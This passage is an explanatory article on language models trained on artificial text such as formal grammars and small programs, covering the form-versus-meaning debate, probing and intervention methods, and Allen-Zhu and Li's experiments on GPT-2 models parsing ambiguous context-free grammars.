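# Language models trained on formal grammars and programs with known semantics

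## Why researchers train language models on artificial text

A language model is a computer program that predicts text one piece at a time. Most learn from natural text, such as books, web pages and computer code that people wrote for their own purposes. Some researchers instead train models on artificial text, which they generate with a grammar, a table of invented facts or a small programming language. Because they know the rules behind the text, they can check whether a model trained only on the text has learned those rules.

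The experiments address an old dispute over whether a model trained only to predict the next token can come to represent what produced the text. Some computational linguists argue that it cannot, at least where meaning is concerned. Others argue that a model must represent what produced the text to predict it well.

### Tokens, hidden states and latent variables

A token is a word, part of a word or a single symbol. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a sequence. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over positions, where xₜ is the actual next token. This procedure does not refer to truth, grammar or meaning.

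Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each layer, the transformer has a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the token's hidden state. A layer updates this vector in two steps. In the first, called attention, the model computes a weight for each earlier position and adds a weighted mixture of the information from those positions. After reading "The keys to the cabinet", a model can predict the next word better by putting weight on "keys", since the plural noun takes "are", not "is". In the second step, the layer transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

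A latent variable is a quantity that helped to generate the text but does not appear in it. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a small example in which a source repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1. The reader sees the digits but has to infer the latent variable, which is the position in the cycle. If the text begins 00, the first 0 must have been the random digit, so a 1 comes next. If it begins 10, two positions are equally likely.

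A context-free grammar is a set of rules that rewrite single symbols into sequences of symbols. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) uses one for statements of logic. Its symbol e can become T (true), F (false), (¬e), (e ∧ e) or (e ∨ e), where ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". Repeated rewriting yields strings such as (((¬T) ∨ F) ∨ (¬T)). The symbol e is a nonterminal, meaning that it stands for a phrase and never appears in the finished string. The link between each e and the part of the string it produced is therefore latent, though here it can be worked out from the brackets. The string also has a value, which is false under the usual rules of logic.

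A program's semantics is what the program does when it runs. Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a transformer on programs that steer a robot around a grid. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, they define semantics through the program trace, the sequence of states a program passes through on a given input. For example, a program that doubles a number and then adds one has the trace 3, 6, 7 on the input 3. Text that records only the program, the input and the output leaves out the intermediate state, 6.

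### The dispute over form and meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between expressions and the communicative intents behind them, and those intents concern something outside language. In one thought experiment, two castaways on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable, and an octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting their replies. It can pass for a castaway in small talk, but when one of them is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because nothing in the messages connects the word "stick" to actual sticks.

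In Bender and Koller's second example, someone trains a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and then asks it to run a program. They call the test unfair because the training data do not include how to execute the code, and say that this is their point. They allow an exception for unit tests, which are short checks in real code that specify what a piece of code should return. A learner equipped to recognise and interpret these would have partial grounding, meaning some link between the text and what it is about.

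Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how far that exception extends. Their learner can ask an oracle, which always answers correctly, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner must build a representation of each expression from finitely many answers. A second procedure must then decide from the representations alone whether two expressions have the same value in any given context.

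If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property called strong transparency, a learner can number expressions so that two get the same number exactly when their values are equal. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string that an oracle declares equal to it.

Without strong transparency, the task can become impossible. The counterexample is a family of languages, based on Python, in which programs test whether n < M. Each program shows its n, but M, which is fixed for the whole language and may be infinite, is hidden. Suppose the learner asks about many values of n up to 1,000 and the test is true each time. M could still be infinite, or it could be 1,001, and the test would give different results in the two cases for every larger n. If the learner asks about larger values and the test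 is still true each time, the same ambiguity remains above the largest value tried.

These assumptions are severe because the learner must make no errors over an unlimited range of numbers. Merrill and colleagues observe that once n has an upper limit, a binary search finds M with about log n questions, and they prove nothing about natural language. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to what a transformer will learn from ordinary programs, where being right nearly always would be a striking success.

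Wu and colleagues tested the idea by training a model with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on equations between logic statements of equal value. A small classifier then used the model's hidden states to judge whether two new statements were equal, and was right 98.8% of the time. When they changed the semantics so that a symbol's value could depend on its surroundings, accuracy fell to 79.9%, still far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy dropped to chance when the training text contained no equations of the form a=a.

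A newer limit comes from information theory. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, write M for the speaker's intended meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context. They split the uncertainty that an utterance leaves about its meaning into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term measures the ambiguity that remains even in context, and the second measures the ambiguity that only context can resolve. The larger the sum, the lower the ceiling on how often anyone can recover M from any representation of U, however much text the model has read. Cheng and Cotterell tested this on Mandarin subtitles, where speakers often drop pronouns. Their ceiling for recovering the pronoun was about 94%. A simple rule that reads the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I" reached 85%, and none of the six models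 they tested did much better. But their "context" includes the earlier conversation, which a model reading a longer text would have. The bound is tightest for isolated sentences. It does not limit recovery when the text fully determines the latent variable, which a designer of artificial text can arrange.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the opposing view in a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it, because compressing the statistics of text requires knowing what in the world creates them.

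Shai and colleagues make that intuition exact for simple sources. An ideal predictor keeps a belief state η, a probability for each state the source might be in, and updates it after each token x:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another, and dividing by the total makes the new probabilities sum to one. The team trained transformers on such sources and found that a linear function could recover the ideal belief states from the hidden states. These belief states contain information beyond the next-token probabilities. In the three-digit cycle, a reader who has seen nothing and a reader who has just seen 01 both give even odds on the next digit, but only the second knows the position in the cycle. On a source where many different belief states give the same next-token prediction, distances between the model's representations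 matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31).

A model can predict sequences well without representing the true state of the process that generated them. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some sources, the vector from which a next-token predictor computes its output need not be a belief state. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that many models that excel at predicting sequences show little bias toward the true underlying model when they transfer to new tasks, and may rely on a coarser version of the state.

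Another argument that models can learn meaning from form relies on how people choose what to write. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) first consider speakers who pick at random among the sentences they believe. For such speakers, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), because after saying x they are as likely to say y as to repeat x. They also prove a similar rule for speakers who balance information against brevity. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the probabilities from many language models do carry semantic information. A test of this type detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the theory, which had not allowed for how redundant human writing is.

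Researchers disagree partly about what "meaning" is. The survey *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites Piantadosi and Hill, who hold that meaning arises from the relations among a system's internal states, so text could supply much of it. The survey itself argues that text contains the relations among concepts but not their content. Researchers can experiment on artificial text without settling this disagreement. Jin and Rinard, for example, set out to test the hypothesis that models trained only on next-token prediction do not model the formal semantics of a programming language. Their programs move a robot on a grid, and the robot's position has an exact value under any definition of meaning.

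### Three claims and the evidence for each

The weakest claim a study can support is that a latent variable can be decoded from a model's hidden states. To test this, researchers freeze the model, record its hidden states on many texts, train a probe (a small classifier) to predict the variable from them, and score the probe on new texts. The score means little without a baseline. Wu and colleagues' probe scored 98.8%, which is impressive because the same probe scored 49.9% on an untrained model of the same design. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the belief states among the inputs, their linear function recovered nothing.

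A stronger claim is that the model, not the probe, computed the variable. Probes also learn, so if the hidden states merely hold a copy of a program's text, a capable probe might learn to run the program itself. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) identifies three routes by which a latent variable affects a probe's score: the text that trained the model, the labels that trained the probe, and the labels used for scoring. Only the first route provides evidence about the model. To isolate it, researchers train a second probe to predict something the model had no reason to learn, such as random labels (a control task) or the results of reassigning what each program instruction does (alternative semantics), and check whether it does worse than the first.

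The strongest claim is that the model uses the variable, meaning that removing or altering it inside the model changes the output as the variable's role predicts. No probe can establish this. Cheng and Cotterell say of their own results that decodability is a necessary first step but not sufficient. Showing use requires intervening on the model by changing its hidden states or attention during a run. The three-digit cycle can illustrate the main methods. The next digit must be 1 after 0110 and 0 after 0010, although the strings differ only in their second digit.

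- Ablation removes part of the model's internal state, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. If that part holds the position in the cycle, the model should become unsure of the next digit. Crude damage can also spoil predictions for unrelated reasons, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence on its own.
- Activation patching copies hidden states from one run into another. A researcher runs the model on 0010, then runs it on 0110 with part of a hidden state from the first run in place. If the prediction flips from 1 to 0, that part carries the position. Copying the entire last hidden state would flip the prediction of any working model, so the informative test copies something smaller or earlier.
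- Attention masking sets chosen attention weights to zero, so that one position can no longer draw on another. If the model relies on the second digit to find its place, blocking all later positions from attending to that digit should leave it uncertain.

### When a representation counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose criteria that overlap with these claims. An observation function α turns a state w of the world into data, and the network's earlier layers f₁ turn the data into hidden states. The hidden states contain a world model if a simple function g, such as a linear probe, recovers from them the same simplified description that another simple function φ gives of the world directly:

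g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In practice, the equation only needs to hold approximately. The functions g and φ must be simple, because without that restriction almost anything would qualify.

Further conditions rule out trivial cases. The world model is *learned* only if no comparably simple function can read it from the input. For example, statistics on which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which capital belongs to which country, so finding geography in hidden states may show only that the network preserved information already in its input. The world model is *emergent* if no simple function can read it from the output either. If one can, the task itself forced the network to represent the world model.

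A world model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output. Li and colleagues' example is a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and had a single neuron that tracked the writer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. A world model is *local* if it works only for some inputs. Li and colleagues expect general-purpose systems to have local world models at most.

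The criteria do not include accuracy. A lookup table of move sequences could predict every board in tic-tac-toe, but it would be odd to say that the table has a model of the game. The criteria also do not require any ability to simulate the results of actions, so they describe a weaker notion than the term "world model" often suggests.

### What is gained and lost with artificial text

All of this is hard to test with natural text. Researchers can't list the true latent variables behind an English paragraph, so they fall back on human labels. They also can't easily rule out that the answer was in the training data. For example, a model that correctly reports what a well-known program prints may have read the output next to the code. Finally, Jin and Rinard's analysis of probing requires comparing a text with the text that different rules would have produced, which is seldom possible when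 nobody controls the rules.

The designer of an artificial corpus knows the value of every latent variable, can keep test items out of the training set, and can change one rule without changing the others, as Wu and colleagues did when they made the logic symbols depend on context. However, Jin and Rinard point out that a finite corpus may fit several sets of rules, so a model could represent states other than the designer's and predict the text just as well.

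Bender and Koller warn that the language of artificial tasks need not resemble natural language, and that researchers must interpret results on them very carefully. Wu and colleagues' results support this warning. After the near-perfect scores on logic, they tested the largest GPT-2 model and BERT, a Google model of the same period, on English sentences where context changes the effect of swapping one expression for another. "Lois believes that Superman can fly" may be true while "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" is false, even though the names refer to the same person. They found little sign that either model represented the difference.

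## GPT-2 models trained on ambiguous context-free grammars

In Wu and colleagues' logic statements, brackets mark where each phrase begins and ends. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) set a harder test in *Physics of Language Models*, using grammars whose strings contain only the digits 1, 2 and 3, with no punctuation to mark the phrases. The strings often run to hundreds of digits, and a short stretch can usually belong to several phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on these strings, then looked for the phrases in the hidden states and for signs of a parsing algorithm in the attention weights.

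### The cfg3 grammars

Each grammar has seven levels. Level 1 contains the root symbol and level 7 contains the digits. In the five main grammars, levels 2 to 6 each have three nonterminals. A rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down. To generate a string, a program starts from the root and works down level by level, replacing every symbol using one of its rules, chosen at random with equal probability. After six rounds, the string has between 2⁶ = 64 and 3⁶ = 729 digits.

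The five grammars differ mainly in how many rules each nonterminal has. The easiest, cfg3b, has two rules per nonterminal. The hardest, cfg3f, has three or four, and half of its strings are longer than 247 digits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that cfg3f can generate more than 10⁸⁰ strings, but there are more than 10¹⁴⁰ possible strings of 300 digits, so a random string is almost never grammatical. Randomly continuing a grammatical beginning almost never produces a grammatical string either.

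The strings are also locally ambiguous. In cfg3f, the nonterminals just above the digits are named 7, 8 and 9, and one of the rules is 7 → 3 1 2. A greedy parser, which labels a phrase as soon as it finds one, would replace every 3 1 2 with a 7. This would sometimes be wrong because, as Allen-Zhu and Li point out, an 8 followed by a 7 can produce 3 3 1 2 2 1, where the 3 1 2 in the middle is made up of the end of one phrase, 3 3 1, and the start of the next, 2 2 1.

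Grammars with more symbols are easier, because a given sequence of symbols is more likely to have only one possible parent. The models had little trouble learning two further grammars in the family, which have up to 81 nonterminals at a level. Even in the hard grammars, the ambiguity is only local. A whole string nearly always has a single parse, so a probe can be scored against a correct answer.

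### Parsing by dynamic programming

The standard way to parse such strings is dynamic programming, which solves a problem by storing the answers to smaller overlapping problems. The stored answers are the values of DP(i, j, a), which is 1 if the symbol a can generate the digits from position i to position j, and 0 if it cannot. A parser works out the short stretches first and combines them into longer ones:

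DP(i, j, a) = 1 if there is a rule a → b c and a position k such that DP(i, k, b) = 1 and DP(k + 1, j, c) = 1

A rule with three symbols on the right has two split points instead of one. A string of length n is grammatical if DP(1, n, root) = 1.

A toy grammar makes the procedure easier to follow:

- root → A B or B A
- A → 1 2 or 1 2 1
- B → 1 2 2 or 2 1

Take the string 1 2 1 2 1. A greedy parser reads 1 2, labels it A, and needs the remaining 1 2 1 to be a B. No rule allows that, so the parser rejects a grammatical string. A dynamic programming parser instead records every stretch that could be a phrase:

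| Positions | Digits | Possible phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 2 | A |
| 2–3 | 2 1 | B |
| 3–4 | 1 2 | A |
| 4–5 | 2 1 | B |
| 1–3 | 1 2 1 | A |
| 3–5 | 1 2 1 | A |

It then looks for an adjacent A and B that together cover the string. The A at positions 1–2 fails because positions 3–5 form only an A, and no rule combines two As. The A at positions 1–3 succeeds because positions 4–5 form a B. No B begins at position 1, so 1 2 1 + 2 1 is the only parse. The table saves much work on long strings, because a string of 250 digits has 31,375 stretches to check but vastly more possible trees.

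A language model has a further difficulty because it must predict each digit before seeing the rest. The toy grammar also generates 1 2 1 2 2, which splits as 1 2 + 1 2 2. After 1 2 1 2, the next digit is therefore equally likely to be 1 or 2. The first phrase may have ended after two digits or three, and a good predictor has to allow for both.

Allen-Zhu and Li describe a second recurrence for this task, in which DP₂(j, a) is 1 if the symbol a can follow the first j digits. This holds if there is a rule b → c a such that b can follow the first i digits and c generates digits i + 1 to j. In the toy string, B can follow the first three digits because an A covers them. A version that uses probabilities instead of ones and zeros, much like the inside-outside algorithm for grammars, gives the probability of each next symbol.

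Both recurrences use the same type of look-up. To complete the root at position 5 of the toy string, a parser needs the result for the A that ended at position 3. In general, a parser at the end of one phrase must retrieve what it stored about the end of an adjacent one. A transformer moves information between positions by attention, so if it parses this way, it should attend from phrase ends to nearby phrase ends.

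### How well the models learned the grammars

The main models have the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, 12 attention heads (separate sets of attention weights) per layer and 86 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li trained them from scratch on 4.9 billion tokens of freshly generated strings, in which each digit is one token. They trained each model only once, so small differences between models may be noise.

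To test completion, Allen-Zhu and Li gave a model the first 50 digits of a new string, let it generate the rest, and used a parser to check whether the result was grammatical. They also had the models generate strings from scratch. This is demanding because one wrong digit among hundreds will usually make the string ungrammatical. They describe the accuracy across the family as near-perfect. The exception is the original GPT-2 design, which did not learn the two hardest grammars well.

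The original design gives each token a vector for its absolute position in the text. Newer designs make attention depend on the distance between tokens, either directly (relative attention) or by rotating the vectors that determine the attention weights (rotary embedding). Distance is the more useful quantity here, since the same phrase can occur anywhere in a string. The effect is visible in the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the grammar's and is zero when they match. The figures for cfg3f are:

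| Model | KL divergence from the grammar |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 (absolute positions) | 0.00455 |
| Rotary embedding | 0.00060 |
| Relative attention | 0.00043 |
| Attention based on distance alone | 0.00093 |
| Fixed uniform attention | 0.00112 |

Allen-Zhu and Li restricted attention in the last two models. In one, the attention weights depend only on the distance between tokens. In the other, the attention weights are fixed before training, and the eight heads in each layer average over the previous 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 tokens, respectively. Even this model matched cfg3f more closely than the original GPT-2 did.

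In the journal version, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) call uniform attention "surprisingly effective" and say it prompted their later work on Canon layers. These layers, introduced in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, mix each token's representation with those of its neighbours. On real text, however, both handicapped models do much worse than ordinary transformers. Some of their success on cfg3 probably comes from the regular spacing of its phrases.

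A model might also score well by memorising a limited set of strings. Allen-Zhu and Li tested for this with the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because repeats start to appear when a sample reaches roughly the square root of the number of possibilities. If 20,000 samples contain no repeats, there are probably at least about 400 million possibilities. They also applied the test to the sequences of nonterminals behind the digits, since a model could reuse a few phrase structures and vary only the digits.

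The models generated strings as varied as the grammar's own. For example, the level-5 sequences that the root produced in cfg3f had no repeats, which implies that there are more such sequences than parameters in the model. The entropy, which measures this variety, was 268 bits for the grammar and 270 for the model with relative attention. A model that had memorised a small subset of strings would have had much lower entropy.

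### Reading phrases out of the hidden states

At each level of the tree, a digit's latent variable is the nonterminal above it. In the toy string, the first three digits are under A and the last two are under B. The training text never includes these labels, and other grammars could have produced the same strings.

An ordinary probe predicts a label for a token from that token's hidden state. It would often fail here for an uninteresting reason. GPT-2's hidden states depend only on the text so far, and the first digit of a phrase rarely reveals what the phrase will be. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore built a multi-head linear probe, which combines hidden states from the whole string:

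Gᵢ(x) = Σᵣ Σₖ w(r, i, k) · fᵣ(Eₖ(x))

Eₖ(x) is the hidden state at position k for the string x. Each fᵣ is a linear function that turns a hidden state into a score for every nonterminal, and there are 16 of them, one per head. The weight w(r, i, k) determines how much head r draws on position k when predicting the label at position i:

w(r, i, k) = exp(⟨Pᵢᵣ, Pₖᵣ⟩) / Σₘ exp(⟨Pᵢᵣ, Pₘᵣ⟩)

The probe learns a vector Pᵢᵣ for each position and head, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. Because the weights do not depend on the digits, the probe's output is still a linear function of the hidden states. The probe can learn that looking ten positions ahead is often useful, but it cannot search for a particular pattern.

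On cfg3f, the probe recovered the lowest phrases perfectly from the original GPT-2, but only about 88% of the labels at level 3 and 85% at level 2, just below the root. With relative attention, both figures were about 93%. The results for cfg3g, the second-hardest grammar, allow a wider comparison. They show the percentage of labels that the probe predicted correctly:

| Model | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
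|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 94.6 | 97.3 |
| Rotary GPT-2 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 96.6 | 97.2 | 99.0 |
| Fixed uniform attention | 100.0 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 98.9 |
| DeBERTa | 100.0 | 99.5 | 95.5 | 85.6 | 90.5 |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 70.8 | 56.4 | 49.4 | 57.0 | 73.1 |

Although the untrained network's parameters are random, the probe does much better on it than the one in three expected from guessing evenly among three nonterminals. The network's hidden states still carry scrambled information about the digits, which the probe can learn to use. Position also helps. In cfg3f, three of the root's four rules begin with the same nonterminal, so a probe that used only position would label the first digit correctly at level 2 in 75% of strings. The rotary model's 99.0% at level 2 is therefore less impressive than it looks. Training made the most difference at level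 4, where it raised the score from 49.4% to 96.6%.

DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, learns to fill in randomly hidden digits using the text on both sides. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that about 20 neighbouring digits may be enough for this, in which case DeBERTa would gain little from working out the largest phrases. Its probe scores are indeed lower than GPT-2's at levels 3 and 2. The probe and the grammar are the same for both models, so if the probe had done the parsing itself, it should have scored about as well on DeBERTa. This suggests that GPT-2 learned to compute at least some of the high-level structure during training on next-digit prediction.

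A second set of probes predicted whether a phrase ends at a given digit. On cfg3f, the rotary model scored 99.8% at level 2, but the untrained network scored 99.4%, because a string has only a few level-2 phrases and "no" is almost always the right answer. The level-5 result is more meaningful. The rotary model scored 98.8% and the untrained network scored 85.6%.

The layered design of cfg3 is unusually regular, since every digit is exactly six steps below the root. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore built 15 more grammars with rules of length 1, which let some branches end earlier than others. GPT-2 learned these almost perfectly too, especially with relative or rotary position encodings. In ten of them, a string can have several complete parses, so a probe would have no single correct parse to recover. The other five mostly avoid this ambiguity, and the probe again recovered the phrases in those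 five.

### What the models hold at phrase ends

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for where in the string the information was by restricting the probe to the hidden state of the digit in question, or to the hidden states of that digit and its two immediate neighbours. This was enough for almost perfect accuracy on digits at the end of a phrase. In the toy string, a probe would be able to identify "A" from the hidden states around the third digit. DeBERTa did not store information about the high-level phrases at these positions.

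The neighbours matter because it is not always clear that a phrase has ended until later digits appear. After 1 2 1 in the toy grammar, the first phrase may have ended at the second digit or the third. If the fourth digit is 2, the fifth is needed to tell which. In cfg3, one extra digit is usually enough.

The low levels of the grammar become decodable earlier in training than the high levels. They are also decodable in earlier layers, while larger phrases become decodable only in the deeper ones. After 2,500 of the 100,000 training steps, the probe's accuracy for the original GPT-2 on cfg3f was 99.5% at level 6 but only 57% at level 4.

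The attention patterns are harder to interpret, because attention in these models depends heavily on distance. Some heads concentrate on nearby digits and others on distant ones, whatever those digits are. To remove this effect, Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted from each attention weight the average weight for tokens the same distance apart:

B(j → i) = A(j → i) − Ā(j − i)

Here A(j → i) is the weight that position j gives to an earlier position i, and Ā(j − i) is the average over all pairs with that separation. The remainder was largest when position i was at the end of a phrase and fell sharply one digit to either side. It was also larger when position j was at the end of a phrase. Among the phrase ends at a given level, the nearest one received the most weight. Different layers specialised in different levels.

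The recurrences predict this pattern, since a parser at the end of one phrase needs the results stored at the ends of adjoining phrases. Subtracting the averages was important because a general preference for nearby digits would also have favoured nearby phrase ends.

### Whether the models use dynamic programming

Allen-Zhu and Li call their results strong evidence that such transformers "largely mimic dynamic programming". They argue that the main ingredients of dynamic programming, stored results and look-ups between them, are visible in the hidden states and the attention. They also say that it is nearly impossible to identify which version of dynamic programming the transformers mimic, that they cannot determine what each neuron does, and that their results may not cover all context-free grammars.

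The probe results alone are weak evidence about which algorithm the model uses, because any method that predicts these strings accurately needs much of the same information. For instance, the digits that can follow a level-2 phrase depend on which nonterminal produced it, so an accurate model must track that nonterminal in some form. The same is true of the belief states that Shai and colleagues studied with simpler sources.

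A dynamic-programming parser stores every candidate phrase in a table, including phrases that don't fit into any complete parse, such as the A at positions 1–2 of the toy string. These probes were not designed to detect such failed candidates, because they predict only the phrases in the tree that generated the string. Finding the failed candidates in the hidden states would be better evidence for a stored table than finding the correct parse.

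The model with fixed uniform attention cannot direct attention to phrase ends, because its attention weights are the same for every string. Yet phrases can be decoded from it as accurately as from the rotary model, and the strings it generates match the grammar only slightly less well. A transformer therefore does not need selective attention between phrase ends to represent phrases. Such attention may still help, or it may be a by-product of learning in models that can attend selectively.

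This does not rule out dynamic programming, because a transformer can do it without selective attention. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) constructed such transformers by hand in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*. These transformers have attention weights that depend only on position. They parse from the bottom up, and their number of layers grows in proportion to the grammar's depth.

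The construction proves that suitable parameters exist, but training may find different ones. It covers only grammars in which all the rules for a given nonterminal have the same length, which excludes cfg3f. Its number of neurons also grows with the number of possible tree shapes. A typical cfg3f string has about a hundred phrases at the lowest level, each of which can have two or three digits, so a similar construction for cfg3f would be impossibly large. A trained GPT-2 with 86 million parameters must use a method that needs fewer neurons or is more approximate.

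Allen-Zhu and Li did not intervene on the model in any of these experiments. They did not remove a stored phrase, swap one for another, or mask the attention between phrase ends to see whether the next digit changed. The phrases are decodable, and the comparisons with DeBERTa and the untrained network are good evidence that the model computed them. But the experiments did not test whether the model uses the phrases, or whether it does so through the look-ups that the attention patterns suggest.

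### Strings with errors

Real text contains mistakes, so Allen-Zhu and Li also tested models on corrupted beginnings. They took the first 50 digits of a grammatical string, gave each digit a 15% chance of being replaced by a random one, and had the model continue from there. A continuation counted as correct if it would have formed a grammatical string when added to the original beginning, so the model had to infer the intended structure despite the errors.

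Models trained only on grammatical strings succeeded about 30% of the time. They had never seen an error, and under the grammar a corrupted beginning usually has a probability of zero, so nothing in their training determined what should follow it. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained models on data with errors of three types:

- Random changes to 15% of the digits raised accuracy to about 79%.
- Random changes to 10% of the nonterminals just above the digits raised it to about 82%.
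- Changes to 5% of those nonterminals, always swapping a given nonterminal for the same alternative, raised it to about 60%.

Accuracy was similar whether all the training strings had errors or only a tenth of them did. High accuracy required a low sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable next token more strongly. At a temperature of 1, where the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, it mostly completed correct beginnings correctly but always completed corrupted ones with more errors. When given no beginning, it produced corrupted strings about as often as they had occurred in training.

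Allen-Zhu and Li call this a "mode switch". Accurate prediction requires it, because whether a string contains errors is a latent variable in this data. A string that already contains an error probably came from the corrupted part of the training set, where more errors follow. A low temperature helps because the correct digit is still the most probable one at most positions. Lowering the temperature works even for models trained only on corrupted strings. Allen-Zhu and Li say, without giving measurements, that Llama and davinci003, a version of GPT-3, also tend to continue ungrammatical prompts with new mistakes.

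### Word categories and the Penn Treebank

English has a larger vocabulary than these grammars. To approximate this, Allen-Zhu and Li assigned a set of words to each of the three digits in one grammar. The generator first produced a string of digits and then replaced each digit with a random word from its set. The models had to learn the three categories of words as well as the grammar.

With 300 words, accuracy was at least 89% in every case and usually near 100%, even when some words belonged to more than one category. With 90 words and overlapping categories, accuracy fell to 70% to 75% for the original GPT-2 but was 92% to 98% with relative attention. The models represented the categories in their first layer, the embedding layer, which converts each token into a vector and gave words from the same category similar vectors.

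For the next experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li extracted a grammar from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that annotators labelled with their phrase structure. They dropped the rules that occurred fewer than 50 times, which left 156. The grammar's strings are sequences of word categories, such as "plural noun", and average 28 tokens.

A model with 135,000 parameters, less than 1/500 the size of the main models, generated grammatical strings about 95% of the time. A model with 1.3 million parameters reached 99%. Models this small could not learn cfg3f.

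The Treebank grammar is easier because its strings are short and contain many local clues. For instance, an adverb followed by an adjective must belong to an adjective phrase, so greedy parsing can recover much of the structure. The grammar's strings also have an entropy of about 60 bits, compared with 268 for cfg3f.

The comparison shows that cfg3f is a harder parsing problem than this grammar, which is much simpler than English. Dropping the rare rules removed a source of difficulty. Allen-Zhu and Li note that such rules require larger networks and longer training. They also argue, citing the experiment with word sets, that adding a vocabulary would not make the grammar harder to learn. But their generator picked each word independently, while in English the verb affects which nouns are likely to follow.

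The greater difficulty of cfg3f also limits what it can show about models of English. Success on cfg3f means that a GPT-2-sized transformer can recover deeply nested phrases from ambiguous text. A model trained on English may seldom need that ability, because local clues and word meanings resolve much of the ambiguity. Allen-Zhu and Li make no claim about how GPT models parse natural language.

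## How parsing emerges during training

Allen-Zhu and Li looked mostly at finished models. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, followed GPT-2-style models through training on random grammars with varying tree shapes. The loss fell in steps, and at each step a probe could decode another phrase from the hidden states. The grammars are simple enough that Parley could calculate the height of the steps from their rules.

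### The inside and outside passes

The best possible predictor for such strings is the inside-outside algorithm, the probabilistic form of the dynamic programming in the previous section. The inside pass calculates α(a, i, j), the probability that a phrase of type a produces exactly the tokens from i to j. For rules with two symbols on the right:

α(a, i, j) = Σ P(a → b c) · α(b, i, k) · α(c, k + 1, j)

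The sum runs over all symbols b and c and all split points k.

The outside pass calculates β(a, i, j), the probability that the grammar produces everything outside tokens i to j, with a phrase of type a filling the gap. It works down from the root. To predict the last of n tokens, it only needs spans that end at position n:

β(a, i, n) = Σ P(b → c a) · α(c, k, i − 1) · β(b, k, n)

The outside pass has to come second because it uses the inside probability of the neighbouring phrase, c.

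The toy grammar from the previous section can illustrate both passes. Its rules are root → A B or B A, A → 1 2 or 1 2 1, and B → 1 2 2 or 2 1. Suppose each symbol's two rules are equally likely and the last digit of 2 1 1 2 ? is missing. The final digits alone allow three readings:

- Positions 3–5 are an A (1 2 1), so the missing digit is 1.
- Positions 3–5 are a B (1 2 2), so it is 2.
- Positions 4–5 are a B (2 1), so it is 1.

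In the inside pass, B produces the opening 2 1 with probability 1/2, A cannot produce it, and no symbol produces 2 1 1. Both readings that end in a B require an A before it, so their probability in the outside pass is zero. For the A at positions 3–5, β is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Since A → 1 2 1 has probability 1/2, the visible digits followed by a 1 have probability 1/8, and the missing digit must be 1.

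In general, β(z, n, n) is the probability of the visible tokens together with a final token z. Dividing it by its sum over all z gives the exact probability of each final token, and no predictor can have a lower average loss than one that outputs these probabilities. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) proved this for masked models, which learn to fill in hidden words as BERT does. They also trained such models on text from an English-like grammar. Their probes recovered approximate parse trees and the probability that a span is a phrase, which combines inside and outside information.

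### Learning when every tree has the same shape

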